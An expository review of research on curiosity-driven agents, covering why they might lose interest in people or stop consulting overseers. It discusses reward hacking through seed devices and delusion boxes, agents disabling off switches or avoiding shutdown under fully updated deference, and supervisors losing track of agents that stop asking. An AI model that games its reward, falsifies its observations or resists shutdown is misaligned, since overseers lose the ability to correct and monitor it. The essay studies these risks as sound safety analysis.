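Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, extends the problem to any agent that maximises an internal reward. Once a knowledgeable agent finds a state with high reward, its "dark room", it will try to stay there. One of Chen's examples is a robot that earns internal reward for washing dirty clothes and so soils clean ones to wash them again. Chen argues from examples like this and offers no proof or experiment.

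The claim is plausible if a state's reward stays the same however long the agent remains there and the agent knows of nothing better. But an agent can stay in a rewarding state and still need outside contact. The laundry robot needs a steady supply of clothes, and Chen's other example, Nick Bostrom's machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, would seek material from further and further away. Such agents are fixated on their reward, but they would end contact only if everything they needed was already in the room.

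For most curious agents, learning uses up the reward. To have a dark room in Chen's sense, such an agent would need a source of reward that never runs out, such as a noisy TV or an endless supply of puzzles it makes for itself.

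## Puzzles an agent can make for itself, and whether people stay interesting

An agent can also give up contact while it is still curious, if novelty is easier to get inside. Suppose the closed room has a machine that prints puzzles, and the agent earns an intrinsic reward of 3.5 per step by solving them. Opening the door to an unexplored corridor would earn an *r* of 4 but carry a penalty of 1, for a net reward of 3. The agent stays in, although it has not saturated and the corridor isn't dull. Contact cost includes any reward the agent gives up, so the machine has in effect raised *c* from 1 to 4.5. If the puzzles contain no information about the corridor, this is a no-contact equilibrium.

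Most of the debate about curiosity-driven agents is about whether one much more capable than us would stay interested in us.

### Schmidhuber's predictions

Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated by people at first and to lose interest later. In an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (Koshy, 2017), he said that AIs will be "super interested" in us and in their own origins as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he thinks, they will care much more about others of their kind and move into space, where there is far more sunlight. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* (2018), he added that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anybody does with things they understand. He sees "some sort of protection through lack of interest" in this.

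One would expect this loss of interest from an agent that earns its reward from learning progress. He gives a different reason for thinking that AIs will then turn to each other. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Boston Consulting Group, he says that most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because they share goals and can therefore collaborate or compete. He expects superintelligent AIs to be interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as frogs are interested in other frogs.

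This second reason has little to do with curiosity. A purely curious agent would find other AIs interesting only while it could not yet predict them. They seem likely to stay unpredictable if they keep learning, but people keep changing too. On this account, people would lose the AIs' attention by changing too slowly, not because the AIs had finished understanding them.

Schmidhuber offers the reassurance that people are smarter than ants and frogs and haven't killed them all. But he also tells Koshy that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, so a lack of interest doesn't protect anyone from accidents. He doesn't expect every AI to be mainly curious, either. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that users will give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones.

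### The seed argument

Schmidhuber presented his theory of curiosity at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to a live account by The New Atlantis (2009), he said a dark room is boring to a robot because nothing changes and the robot can completely compress what it senses. Music is more interesting because it contains regularities the robot has yet to find. He explained science and art the same way, as the discovery of shorter descriptions.

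Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected during the questions after the talk. He and Nate Soares give the argument at length in *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As they read him, Schmidhuber wants to give superintelligent AIs a single goal, which is to find simple explanations for everything they have observed. People produce science and art, so such an AI should regard them as natural allies. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people would serve this goal better than static on a television screen, but they think the AI could do far better by building a device that works as follows:

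1. The device picks a short secret number, the seed.
2. It feeds the seed to a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose long output looks random although the seed determines every digit.
3. It shows the AI the output, in which the AI can't find a pattern.
4. It reveals the seed, and the whole output suddenly has a very simple explanation.

The AI can repeat this with as many devices as it can build. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that doing so would satisfy its goal thousands or millions of times more per second than keeping people alive and talking to them. A human might find the scheme hollow, but nothing in its goal would make the AI avoid hollowness.

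In MIRI's 2016 talk *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky describes a version with encryption. A device encrypts a stream of 1s with a secret key, then reveals the key. What looked like a long random stream turns out to be all 1s. He argues more broadly that designers think of the ways to achieve a goal that appeal to them, while the machine searches a different and larger set of options.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this point with an experiment on beetles. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael J. Wade and his colleagues selected for groups of beetles whose populations grew slowly. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, where one might have hoped for beetles that ate moderately. This illustrates how a selection process can satisfy a criterion in a way nobody wanted. It is weak evidence about curious AIs, though, because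 evolution doesn't plan and the beetles had no reward for learning.

The objection also applies less directly to outside contact than to interest in people. A superintelligent AI that wanted more devices would need materials and energy, so it might go outside more often to get them, even as its interest in people ended. An agent in a room with an ordinary computer could run the generator there and wouldn't need to go outside for materials or energy.

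Schmidhuber writes in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* that his agents "never stop generating novel & surprising stuff". Even if that is true, they may not need the outside world to generate it.

### What a revealed seed is worth

Suppose a seed has 128 bits and the device turns it into a million bits of output. Before the device reveals the seed, an agent with limited computing power has to store all million bits, because it can't test every possible seed. Afterwards, it needs only the 128 bits and a note of which program to run, so its record of the past shrinks by almost a million bits.

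Suppose an agent is rewarded for compressing its observations. If an hour's conversation with a person lets it shorten its record by 10,000 bits, a device that lets it save that much every second earns the agent 3,600 times as much reward per unit of time. The agent then has an overwhelming reason to choose the device.

Whether the agent keeps getting rewards from the device depends on how the designer calculates progress. Schmidhuber's reward compares the old model with the improved one on the same observations. The first time a device reveals its seed, the agent has to learn that seeds explain outputs, and its model improves a great deal. Once the model automatically tries any seed it sees, the old model can compress the next device's output as well as the new one can, so the improvement is about zero. A simpler reward for any reduction in the size of the agent's record would be a million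 bits every time a device revealed its seed.

The seed argument is therefore strongest against the simpler reward. Under Schmidhuber's stricter comparison, the agent would need to keep making devices that work in new ways, such as a new cipher each week. Designing them might still take less effort than learning from people.

Long outputs lose most of their advantage under information gain. If the agent knows how the device works, only the seed is unknown. A 128-bit seed has at most 128 bits of entropy, so the agent can't expect to gain more than that from a million bits of output and the seed together. An ideal agent with unlimited computing time could work out the seed from the early output, and the official answer would then teach it nothing.

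| How the agent calculates its reward | First device | Each later device of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Any reduction in the size of its record | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Improvement of the new model over the old one | About 1,000,000 bits | About 0 |
| Information gain about the device's hidden seed | At most 128 bits, plus whatever the agent learns about how it works | At most 128 bits |
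| Information gain about how the device works | Whatever the agent didn't yet know | 0 |

Even 128 bits a second could be enough to keep an agent from seeking outside contact, and it wouldn't need a generator to get them. Looking through a well-shuffled pack of 52 cards gives about 226 bits of information about their order. An agent that values information about the present state of its surroundings can shuffle the cards, look through them and shuffle again. The limit of *H*/*c* on contact with a fixed world doesn't apply to the cards, because every shuffle creates new uncertainty.

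An agent that values only lasting rules would tire of the cards once it understood shuffling. But it would have no reason to check whether someone had entered the corridor since it last looked, because that is a fact about the present. The designer of a monitoring agent therefore can't simply exclude facts about the present. Rewarding the agent only for information about the corridor would be safer, since the cards reveal nothing about the corridor, but the agent would then lose interest in everything else.

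A curiosity-driven agent will stay interested in people only while studying them teaches it more per unit of effort than anything else it could do, including studying other AIs. People are arguably a special subject. They are, for example, the best available clue to what intelligent aliens might be like, and an AI might need a very long time to learn all it can about that from them. But it could still lose interest before then if it could learn faster from something else.

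### The delusion box

The seed device sits in the world and produces real observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a more direct way to manufacture experience, a "delusion box" placed between an ideal agent and its environment. The agent writes the box's program, which can replace any observation with a false one before it reaches the agent.

Ring and Orseau argue that three of their four kinds of agent would use the box. A reward-seeking agent would program it to show the highest possible reward at every step. An agent with a fixed goal would program it to show that the goal had been reached. An agent that earns its reward from correct predictions would program it to show something completely predictable, which would have the same effect as staying in a dark room. Once deluded, these agents would care about the real world only as far as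 it threatened their survival.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge, and false observations are no use to it because it wrote the program and already knows what the box will show. Only the real environment can give it information it couldn't have worked out, so it has a reason not to tamper with its observations.

This result is encouraging for designers of curious agents, but it assumes unlimited computing power. A real agent can easily write a program whose output it can't predict, for example by seeding a pseudo-random generator with the last few digits of a clock. That program then works as a delusion box. The ideal agent refuses false observations because it seeks information it doesn't already have, and a real agent rewarded for surprise or for the size of its record may choose them for the same reason. This is an inference from the two arguments, and Ring and Orseau did not test trained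 agents.

### Exploring first and repeating afterwards

A capable agent might also stop looking for novelty because it never valued novelty for itself. Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that a rational agent need not ever get bored and go exploring. People, he says, want a steady trickle of new things for its own sake. An AI that only wants to make paperclips would first work hard to find better ways to make them. As the search yielded less, it would spend less time thinking and more time repeating the best method it knew.

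Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* with an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe, so it has to try them. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years and one galaxy on trying recipes, without repeating any. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. In this example, it would spend a billionth of its resources on exploration and then never explore again.

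Such an agent is curious only as a means to an end. Yudkowsky and Soares call the useful part of curiosity "value of information", an estimate of how much a piece of knowledge would help. The agent can still investigate questions with no obvious use. If checking odd patches of dirt has occasionally led to buried treasure, it can learn to check them whenever that takes little effort, without enjoying it.

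They also suggest that an AI with a basic drive to explore might replace it with this more efficient calculation. That seems doubtful for a purely curious agent. In the same text, they explain that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent that values discovery for its own sake would refuse a change that led to fewer discoveries. The replacement makes more sense for a curious agent that also has other goals.

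### One human day

A taste for novelty doesn't guarantee an interest in people either. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who get bored more easily than we do because they see more things as repetitions. They might look at one day in one person's life and never bother with the rest of us.

Suppose an observer incurs a contact penalty of 1 for each day it watches a person, and the first day is worth 10. If each further day is worth half as much as the one before, the fifth day is worth only 0.625, so the observer stops after four days. If a stricter observer values each further day at only a twentieth of the one before, the second day is worth 0.5, so that observer stops after one day.

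The stricter observer may correctly judge this person's second day to be repetitive but wrongly assume the same of everyone else. If it treats all people as equally repetitive, it will stop contact prematurely and never meet anyone who would prove it wrong.

Yudkowsky also considers the opposite case, in which the aliens find a video game new again whenever the pixels are a slightly different shade. They would never get bored, but to us they would seem to be doing the same thing forever. A designer who wants an agent to stay interested in people therefore has to choose how finely it distinguishes between experiences. If the distinctions are too coarse, every day will seem the same to the agent, and if they are too fine, it will find flickering pixels as interesting as people.

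Several readers objected to *In Praise of Boredom*. One doubted that people want novelty in Yudkowsky's sense, since many are happy to succeed the same way year after year and want a new car mainly for status. Others discussed people who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times. One reply was that these players may notice finer details each time, and another was that playing with friends makes the game much more complex. If so, some repetition seems empty only because the observer misses the details.

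The most important objection is that boredom is useful in any efficient search, because a good searcher avoids sampling the same region repeatedly while most of the space is unexplored. The commenter who made this point argued that Yudkowsky's paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has exhausted its search, so the example doesn't show that optimisers lack boredom. In a later exchange, the same side argued that learning to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments are so large.

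This is a good argument that a capable agent would stay in contact for longer than Yudkowsky's picture suggests, but it doesn't show that contact would continue once the search was over. Both sides accept that exploration becomes less useful as the agent finds better methods, and they disagree mainly about how long that takes. The argument is stronger if the world keeps changing in ways that affect the agent's goal, since the search then has no natural end.

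### Musk's claim and the replies

Elon Musk popularized the hopeful version of the argument when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023. He said that a maximally curious AI, one that tries to understand the universe, would be pro-humanity because a universe with people in it is much more interesting than one without. Schmidhuber also predicts early interest in people, but Musk's claim requires that interest to last.

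Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of claim in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*. They doubt that a superintelligent AI would value fascination, since it could learn what is useful in other ways. Even if it did and found people interesting, they expect it could put the matter and energy we use into something more interesting. It might, for example, build other minds to study. An AI that cared about history might keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged and no longer need living people.

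Scott Alexander, in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), objects that being studied can be bad for the subject, since scientists are curious about fruit flies and their experiments usually harm the flies. The objection about better uses of matter is that an AI may lose interest in people, whereas Alexander's is that it may treat them badly even if it stays interested.

A curious AI would compare people with everything else it could study or build in their place, including the seed device, other AIs and simulated societies. Musk compares them only with bare rock, which is surely less interesting. The AI's interest in people would also have to outweigh the resources needed to observe them, and it could do so for a century and then no longer be enough.

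### Language models that set their own tasks

In recent experiments, language models invent tasks and then train on them, which provides some evidence on whether an agent will run out of puzzles to make for itself. The models earn reward for setting tasks of suitable difficulty and for solving them, which resembles a reward for learning progress. But they can't choose to break off contact, so the evidence applies to withdrawal only by analogy.

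In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues train one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short computer program with an input, and a Python interpreter runs it to find the output. The solver must work out the output, a possible input or the program itself from the other parts. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a task the solver gets right a quarter of the time gives a reward of 0.75.

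Without any outside training tasks, a coding model with 7 billion parameters improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 percentage points, from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. A model can evidently learn a great deal from puzzles it makes for itself. But these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, and the interpreter reliably corrected their mistakes.

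*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter. A challenger writes mathematics questions, and a solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets the most reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one, and it loses reward for writing similar questions. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning.

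The challenger kept producing questions, but over three rounds the share of answers labeled correct that really were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. The challenger is rewarded for how much the solver's attempts disagree, regardless of whether the answers are true, so it could keep earning reward from questions that no longer taught the solver anything true. An agent with this reward would have no incentive to look outside for corrections, and might treat its own confusion as a sign that a problem is interesting.

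Liu, Jin and colleagues tested the effect of outside material in *SPICE* (2025). One model plays two roles: a challenger that reads documents from a large collection and writes questions about them, and a reasoner that answers without seeing the documents. The documents supply facts that neither role could have invented, and answers that don't depend on the model's own vote. Across several base models, average scores rose by 8.9 points on mathematics and 9.8 on general reasoning, and the method did better than self-play without documents.

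Even a small amount of human material may help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes how unguided self-play can level off quickly or even get worse, partly because the questions become less varied. Its method, R-Few, adds a small set of human-written examples to the challenger's instructions and to training. With Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Few scored 3 points higher than R-Zero on mathematics.

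Outside material improved learning in both comparisons, but the researchers supplied it and the models gave up nothing to get it. A model that had to give something up for each document would read one only if it expected the document to raise its reward. In R-Zero's design, questions that merely split the solver's answers raise the reward just as well, so the model could keep its reward high without getting any documents.

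## When the outside source is a person or another agent

Unlike corridors and documents, people and other agents respond to what a curious agent does. A person can answer its questions, stop it from acting or lose patience with it. Another agent may have something to report but keep quiet because it expects to be ignored. Contact can therefore end for reasons that have little to do with how much the curious agent still has to learn.

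### An agent that asks less and less

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains how Mentee, the cautious agent mentioned earlier, leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or defers, letting the mentor pick the action. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but Mentee's designer has to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster.

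Mentee starts with one prior over the worlds it might be in and another over the policies its mentor might follow. It then estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor took over for a spell of *m* steps. Its probability of deferring is a sum over spells of every length, and each term in the sum is

1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) × min { 1, (η/*m*)*V* }

where *V* is the expected information gain from the spell and η is a constant set by the designer. Each length *m* appears *m* times in the sum, once with the present value of *V* and once with its value at each of the *m* − 1 steps before. A promising spell therefore keeps the probability up for long enough that the mentor may finish it.

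For a single step, the first factor is 1/2. If η is 1 and Mentee expects to learn 0.2 units from one step with its mentor, that term adds 0.1 to the probability of deferring. Once it expects to learn only 0.002 units, the term adds 0.001.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The first result follows from the entropy limit, as it did for Inq. The second holds because once Mentee expects to learn almost nothing more from its mentor, it can predict the reward it would get by following the mentor's policy, and it would change its own plans if they kept earning less. If Mentee always deferred, it would also match the mentor, but it could never do better, and the mentor would never be free to do anything else.

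An approximate version of Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp or Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only 6.7 percent of steps. The probability of deferring fell slowly, and the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser it had already found.

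The proof assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy, which chooses actions based only on the history Mentee has seen. A mentor who hears on the radio that a bridge has collapsed breaks this assumption, because the news is not in that history. If Mentee defers on only one step in a thousand by then, it will probably reach the bridge before it next defers. This is inferred from the assumption, since the mentor in the grid never learned anything new.

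### What a question is worth

Mentee defers in order to learn, but an agent can also defer to avoid a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to satisfy a person's preferences but isn't sure what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once bypasses the person, for example by disabling the off switch.

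Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with zero for being switched off. If the person always makes the right choice, deferring adds

Δ = E[ max(*U*, 0) ] − max( E[*U*], 0 )

The first term is the robot's expected value if the person picks the better of acting and not acting. The second is its highest expected value if it decides alone.

Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −1, and the robot is 60 percent confident that it is worth +1. Acting alone is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot defers, the person allows the action only when it is worth +1, so deferring is worth 0.6 on average, which is 0.4 more than acting alone. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of confidence and the information the robot would gain from a reliable answer.

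| Confidence in +1 | Deciding alone | Deferring | What deferring adds | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person never leaves the robot worse off, and leaves it strictly better off whenever it is unsure if the action will turn out well or badly. But their game has no penalty for asking. With a contact penalty of 0.02, the robot in the example stops deferring once it is more than 98 percent confident.

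A purely curious agent would value the same answers differently, because information gain doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −1. At 99 percent confidence, acting alone is now worth slightly less than zero, so without help the robot should do nothing. Deferring is still worth 0.99, so it adds almost a hundred times as much as before. The answer still carries only 0.08 bits, so a purely curious agent has no more reason to ask than it did when the bad outcome was worth −1.

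### When the person makes mistakes or can't see

Mistakes by the person have the same effect as a higher penalty for contact. If the person chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, deferring adds only 0.3 when the robot is 60 percent confident and nothing when it is 90 percent confident. Above 90 percent, the robot does better alone even if there is no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the person errs mainly when little is at stake. Their example of someone who should not be deferred to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

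A designer could keep the robot asking by making it less confident than its evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but past a certain point the robot produced less value for the person. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Designers can also make the opposite error by accident and build an agent with too little uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had simulated robots learn a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons, such as choices between risottos with different amounts of butter. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues compare the first robot to an ordinary neural network. An agent like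 this would not ask even on its first day, however little it had learned.

They also prove that if messages carry any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who value an off switch not to penalise messages.

Private information can make even a rational person's answer less useful. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for, but neither knows both. All four combinations are equally likely:

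| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to approve when the version is 2.0 and refuse when it is 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which gives 1.75. It therefore skips half its questions even though the person is rational and asking carries no penalty.

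Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has observed. In this example, the person would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. But in some games, limited communication makes the assistant defer less, and so does giving the person more information. An agent may stop asking because its questions leave out too much, in which case the remedy is to make them more informative rather than more frequent.

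### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is unsure what the person wants. It can also learn this by watching people, so its reason to defer may run out. MIRI calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". As Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts, MIRI raised it against the approach of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The argument has four steps:

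1. The agent learns everything it can about what people want.
2. Some uncertainty may remain that no observation could remove. The agent averages over it, and so behaves as if it had a single fixed goal.
3. No further answer could improve its choice, so it has no reason to defer.
4. An agent that foresees this may avoid being switched off now, so that it can act later on what it will have learned.

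Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game the robot learns only from the person's decision, but they note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. Extending their example shows when the robot would benefit from doing this. Suppose the robot is 60 percent confident that an action is good, and could find out with 99 percent accuracy by watching people for a month. Watching and then deciding alone is worth 0.59. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth slightly more, at 0.6, but deferring to a person who errs 10 percent of the time is worth only 0.5, so the robot would keep watching such people but stop asking them anything.

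Because the game has only one round, it also leaves out a reason for the robot to avoid being switched off. Freedman and Gleave point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that a robot with more decisions ahead loses the chance to learn and act in all of them if someone switches it off.

One reply to MIRI is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to ask. On this view, the danger is a prior that leaves out people's true preferences, which would cause problems with or without an off switch. Another reply is that no real agent will lose all its uncertainty, and that designers can inspect what an agent has learned before they rely on it.

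These replies show that deference isn't the root of the problem, but losing deference is still unsafe. Suppose a care robot's prior allows for only two goals, a quiet home and a tidy one, and the resident actually wants visitors. The robot can't learn this however long it watches her. When she complains, it will take the complaint as a confused request for quiet or tidiness. By then it has no reason to let her stop it, even though this is the kind of case where being able to stop it matters most.

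MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Ryan Carey's response to the off-switch game, makes the related argument that an agent should obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified component works, even if its prior or reward function is partly wrong.

This debate is about agents that serve people, so it applies to curious agents only by analogy. A purely curious agent also stops asking people once it has finished learning about them. Unlike the care robot, it would have no reason to ask even if it knew its actions might harm them.

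### Training models to stop asking

Some researchers want agents to ask fewer questions. A language model that interviews a patient should stop once it knows enough for a diagnosis, since further questions waste time and can mislead it. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to recognise this point.

Their training data consists of pairs of simulated interviews between a doctor and a patient. In one interview of each pair, the last question and answer raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percent, and the right decision is to stop. The other interview differs only in its last question, which is less useful and leaves the chance of success below 30 percent, so the right decision is to continue. Another language model writes an explanation for each decision. The pairs are meant to prevent the model from learning a shortcut, such as stopping whenever an interview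 is long.

A model trained on ordinary examples did learn the shortcut, becoming more likely to stop as interviews got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. The original model rarely stopped. After training on the pairs, the model became sharply more likely to stop at the points where the diagnosis became much more reliable, and it did better than a rule that always stops after the same number of questions. It still had an advantage, though a smaller one, on skin conditions, which weren't in its training data.

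The trained models still made many mistakes. Liu and colleagues built 102 test interviews, half with enough information and half without. The full method made the right decision in 66 percent, compared with 57 percent for the original model and 85 percent for a version trained on the pairs without explanations. The full method's internal representations seemed to generalise better, but the test set for that comparison was very small. The patients were simulated, and the models learned by imitation instead of from a curiosity reward. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to judge when it knows enough, but it does not show that a curious agent would learn to do so.

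Other algorithms ask for help while they are still acting. Cohen and colleagues list several older rules for when to ask, such as when a very low reward is likely or when the situation is unlike any familiar one. They also describe an agent by Vanessa Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has seen its mentor do the same there. This agent's total loss stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, though the proof covers only worlds with a finite number of fully visible states.

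Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that can make irreparable mistakes. They prove that in general such an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, however, there is an algorithm for which both the rate of questions and the loss compared with the mentor approach zero. As with Inq's exploration, the agent may still never stop asking.

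### When fewer questions are a hazard

A fall in questions can be a success or a hazard, depending on whether the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose two robots play the off-switch game with payoffs of +1 and −1, and each question subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. Both are 99 percent confident that their actions are good, so both stop asking. The first is right 99 times in 100, so a question would add only 0.01 on average, and the robot gains 0.01 each time it doesn't ask. The second is right only 90 times in 100, so a question would add 0.1 on average, and the robot loses 0.08 each time it doesn't ask. An observer who only counted questions couldn't tell the two robots apart, and the second robot can't find its error unless it sees the results of its actions.

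Stopping too early can do more harm when an agent keeps dealing with the same people. A model that stops questioning one patient will start again with the next, so the mistake affects only one diagnosis. But if a robot that runs a building for years concludes in March that the residents have nothing more to tell it, it may miss everything they learn afterwards.

A question can also be useful to the person who receives it, because it reveals what the agent is about to do. Neither information gain nor the value of a better decision includes this benefit unless the designer adds it. A supervisor who relies on an agent's questions to keep track of its plans could therefore lose track of them when the agent stops asking, even if stopping was right by the agent's own standard. A fall in questions is a success only if the agent's confidence is justified, the agent would ask again if things changed,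 and nobody needs the questions for another reason.

### Silence between two agents

Two agents can stay silent even though both would benefit from talking. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model, in which a speaker knows something that a listener needs for a decision and sends a free message (economists call this "cheap talk"). The more their preferred decisions differ, the vaguer the speaker's messages become.

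There is also always an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, even if the speaker and listener have identical interests. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, and if the messages are meaningless, the listener has no reason to pay attention to them.

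If sending a message lowers the speaker's payoff, the speaker in such an equilibrium sends none. In a hypothetical example, a corridor is equally likely to be open or blocked. The speaker can see which, and the listener has to guess. Both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a message subtracts 0.1 from both payoffs. The table shows their expected payoff.

| | Listener uses messages | Listener ignores messages |
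|---|---|---|
| Speaker reports what it sees | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Speaker stays silent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Talking gives a payoff of 0.9 and silence gives 0.5, so both agents would prefer to talk. But if the listener ignores messages, a speaker that starts reporting reduces the payoff from 0.5 to 0.4. If the speaker is silent, the listener gains nothing by paying attention. Neither agent can raise the payoff alone, and neither sees evidence that the other would cooperate.

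This silence depends heavily on what the speaker believes. Reporting is worth 0.4 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the probability the speaker assigns to the listener using the message. This is more than 0.5 when *q* is above 0.2, so the speaker needs to see only a modest chance of being heard to start a conversation.

The listener might also reason that a speaker with the same interests wouldn't give up 0.1 to send noise. If the two share a language, a single unexpected message of "blocked" could then end the silence. If the speaker has only two unfamiliar tones to choose from, the listener may realise that a tone means something but still not know which state it stands for.

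Agents that do cooperate can send fewer messages by using silence as a signal. If the speaker sends a message only when the corridor is blocked, the listener can take silence to mean that it is open. Because each message reduces the payoff, sending one only half the time raises the payoff from 0.9 to 0.95. But the listener can no longer tell a speaker that has withdrawn from one that is silent because the corridor is open. If the speaker has withdrawn, the listener will assume every day that the corridor is open and be wrong half the time. People make the same mistake when they take a withdrawn monitoring agent's silence to mean that no pipe has burst.

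### Why a curious listener doesn't help

Making the listener curious would not end the silence, even though a reliable report about the corridor carries a full bit of information, because the listener can only learn from messages that arrive. If it expects the speaker to stay silent, it expects no information from monitoring the channel, so any penalty for monitoring is enough to make it stop. Even if it monitors the channel without penalty, it still hears nothing.

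If messages carry no penalty and the speaker sends random ones, the channel is another noisy TV. A listener rewarded for prediction error may keep attending to it, but learns nothing from it about the corridor.

The listener's curiosity can help only by changing the speaker's expectations. A speaker that knows the listener is curious and acts on what it learns will put *q* well above 0.2 and start reporting. If the speaker doesn't know, the listener could reveal its curiosity by asking a question. If the question and the answer each reduced the payoff by 0.1, the payoff would be 0.8, still better than silence. But the speaker might ignore questions just as the listener ignores reports, and then asking would only reduce the payoff by 0.1.

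A more promising approach is to make the speaker patient. Suppose the listener would learn to trust the messages after 20 of them. The speaker loses 0.1 on each message, or 2 in total, then gains 0.4 in every later round, so it recovers the loss after five more rounds. A far-sighted speaker that understands this will keep sending messages, while one that judges each message by its immediate result will give up long before the twentieth.

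### Experiments with learned communication

Researchers have had much the same difficulty training agents to invent their own codes. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) used a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been in the room. With four prisoners, agents that learned separately by ordinary reinforcement learning did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Agents did better when the researchers passed the listener's errors back through the channel during training, so that the speaker could learn how to change its messages. Two independent agents in the real world usually can't pass errors back this way.

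Agents can also seem to communicate when their messages barely influence each other. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained agents on small games with a communication channel. The agents sent messages that matched their own next actions, so they seemed to be announcing their plans, but the messages had almost no effect on what the other agents did. A researcher who looked only at the speakers would have wrongly concluded that communication had succeeded.

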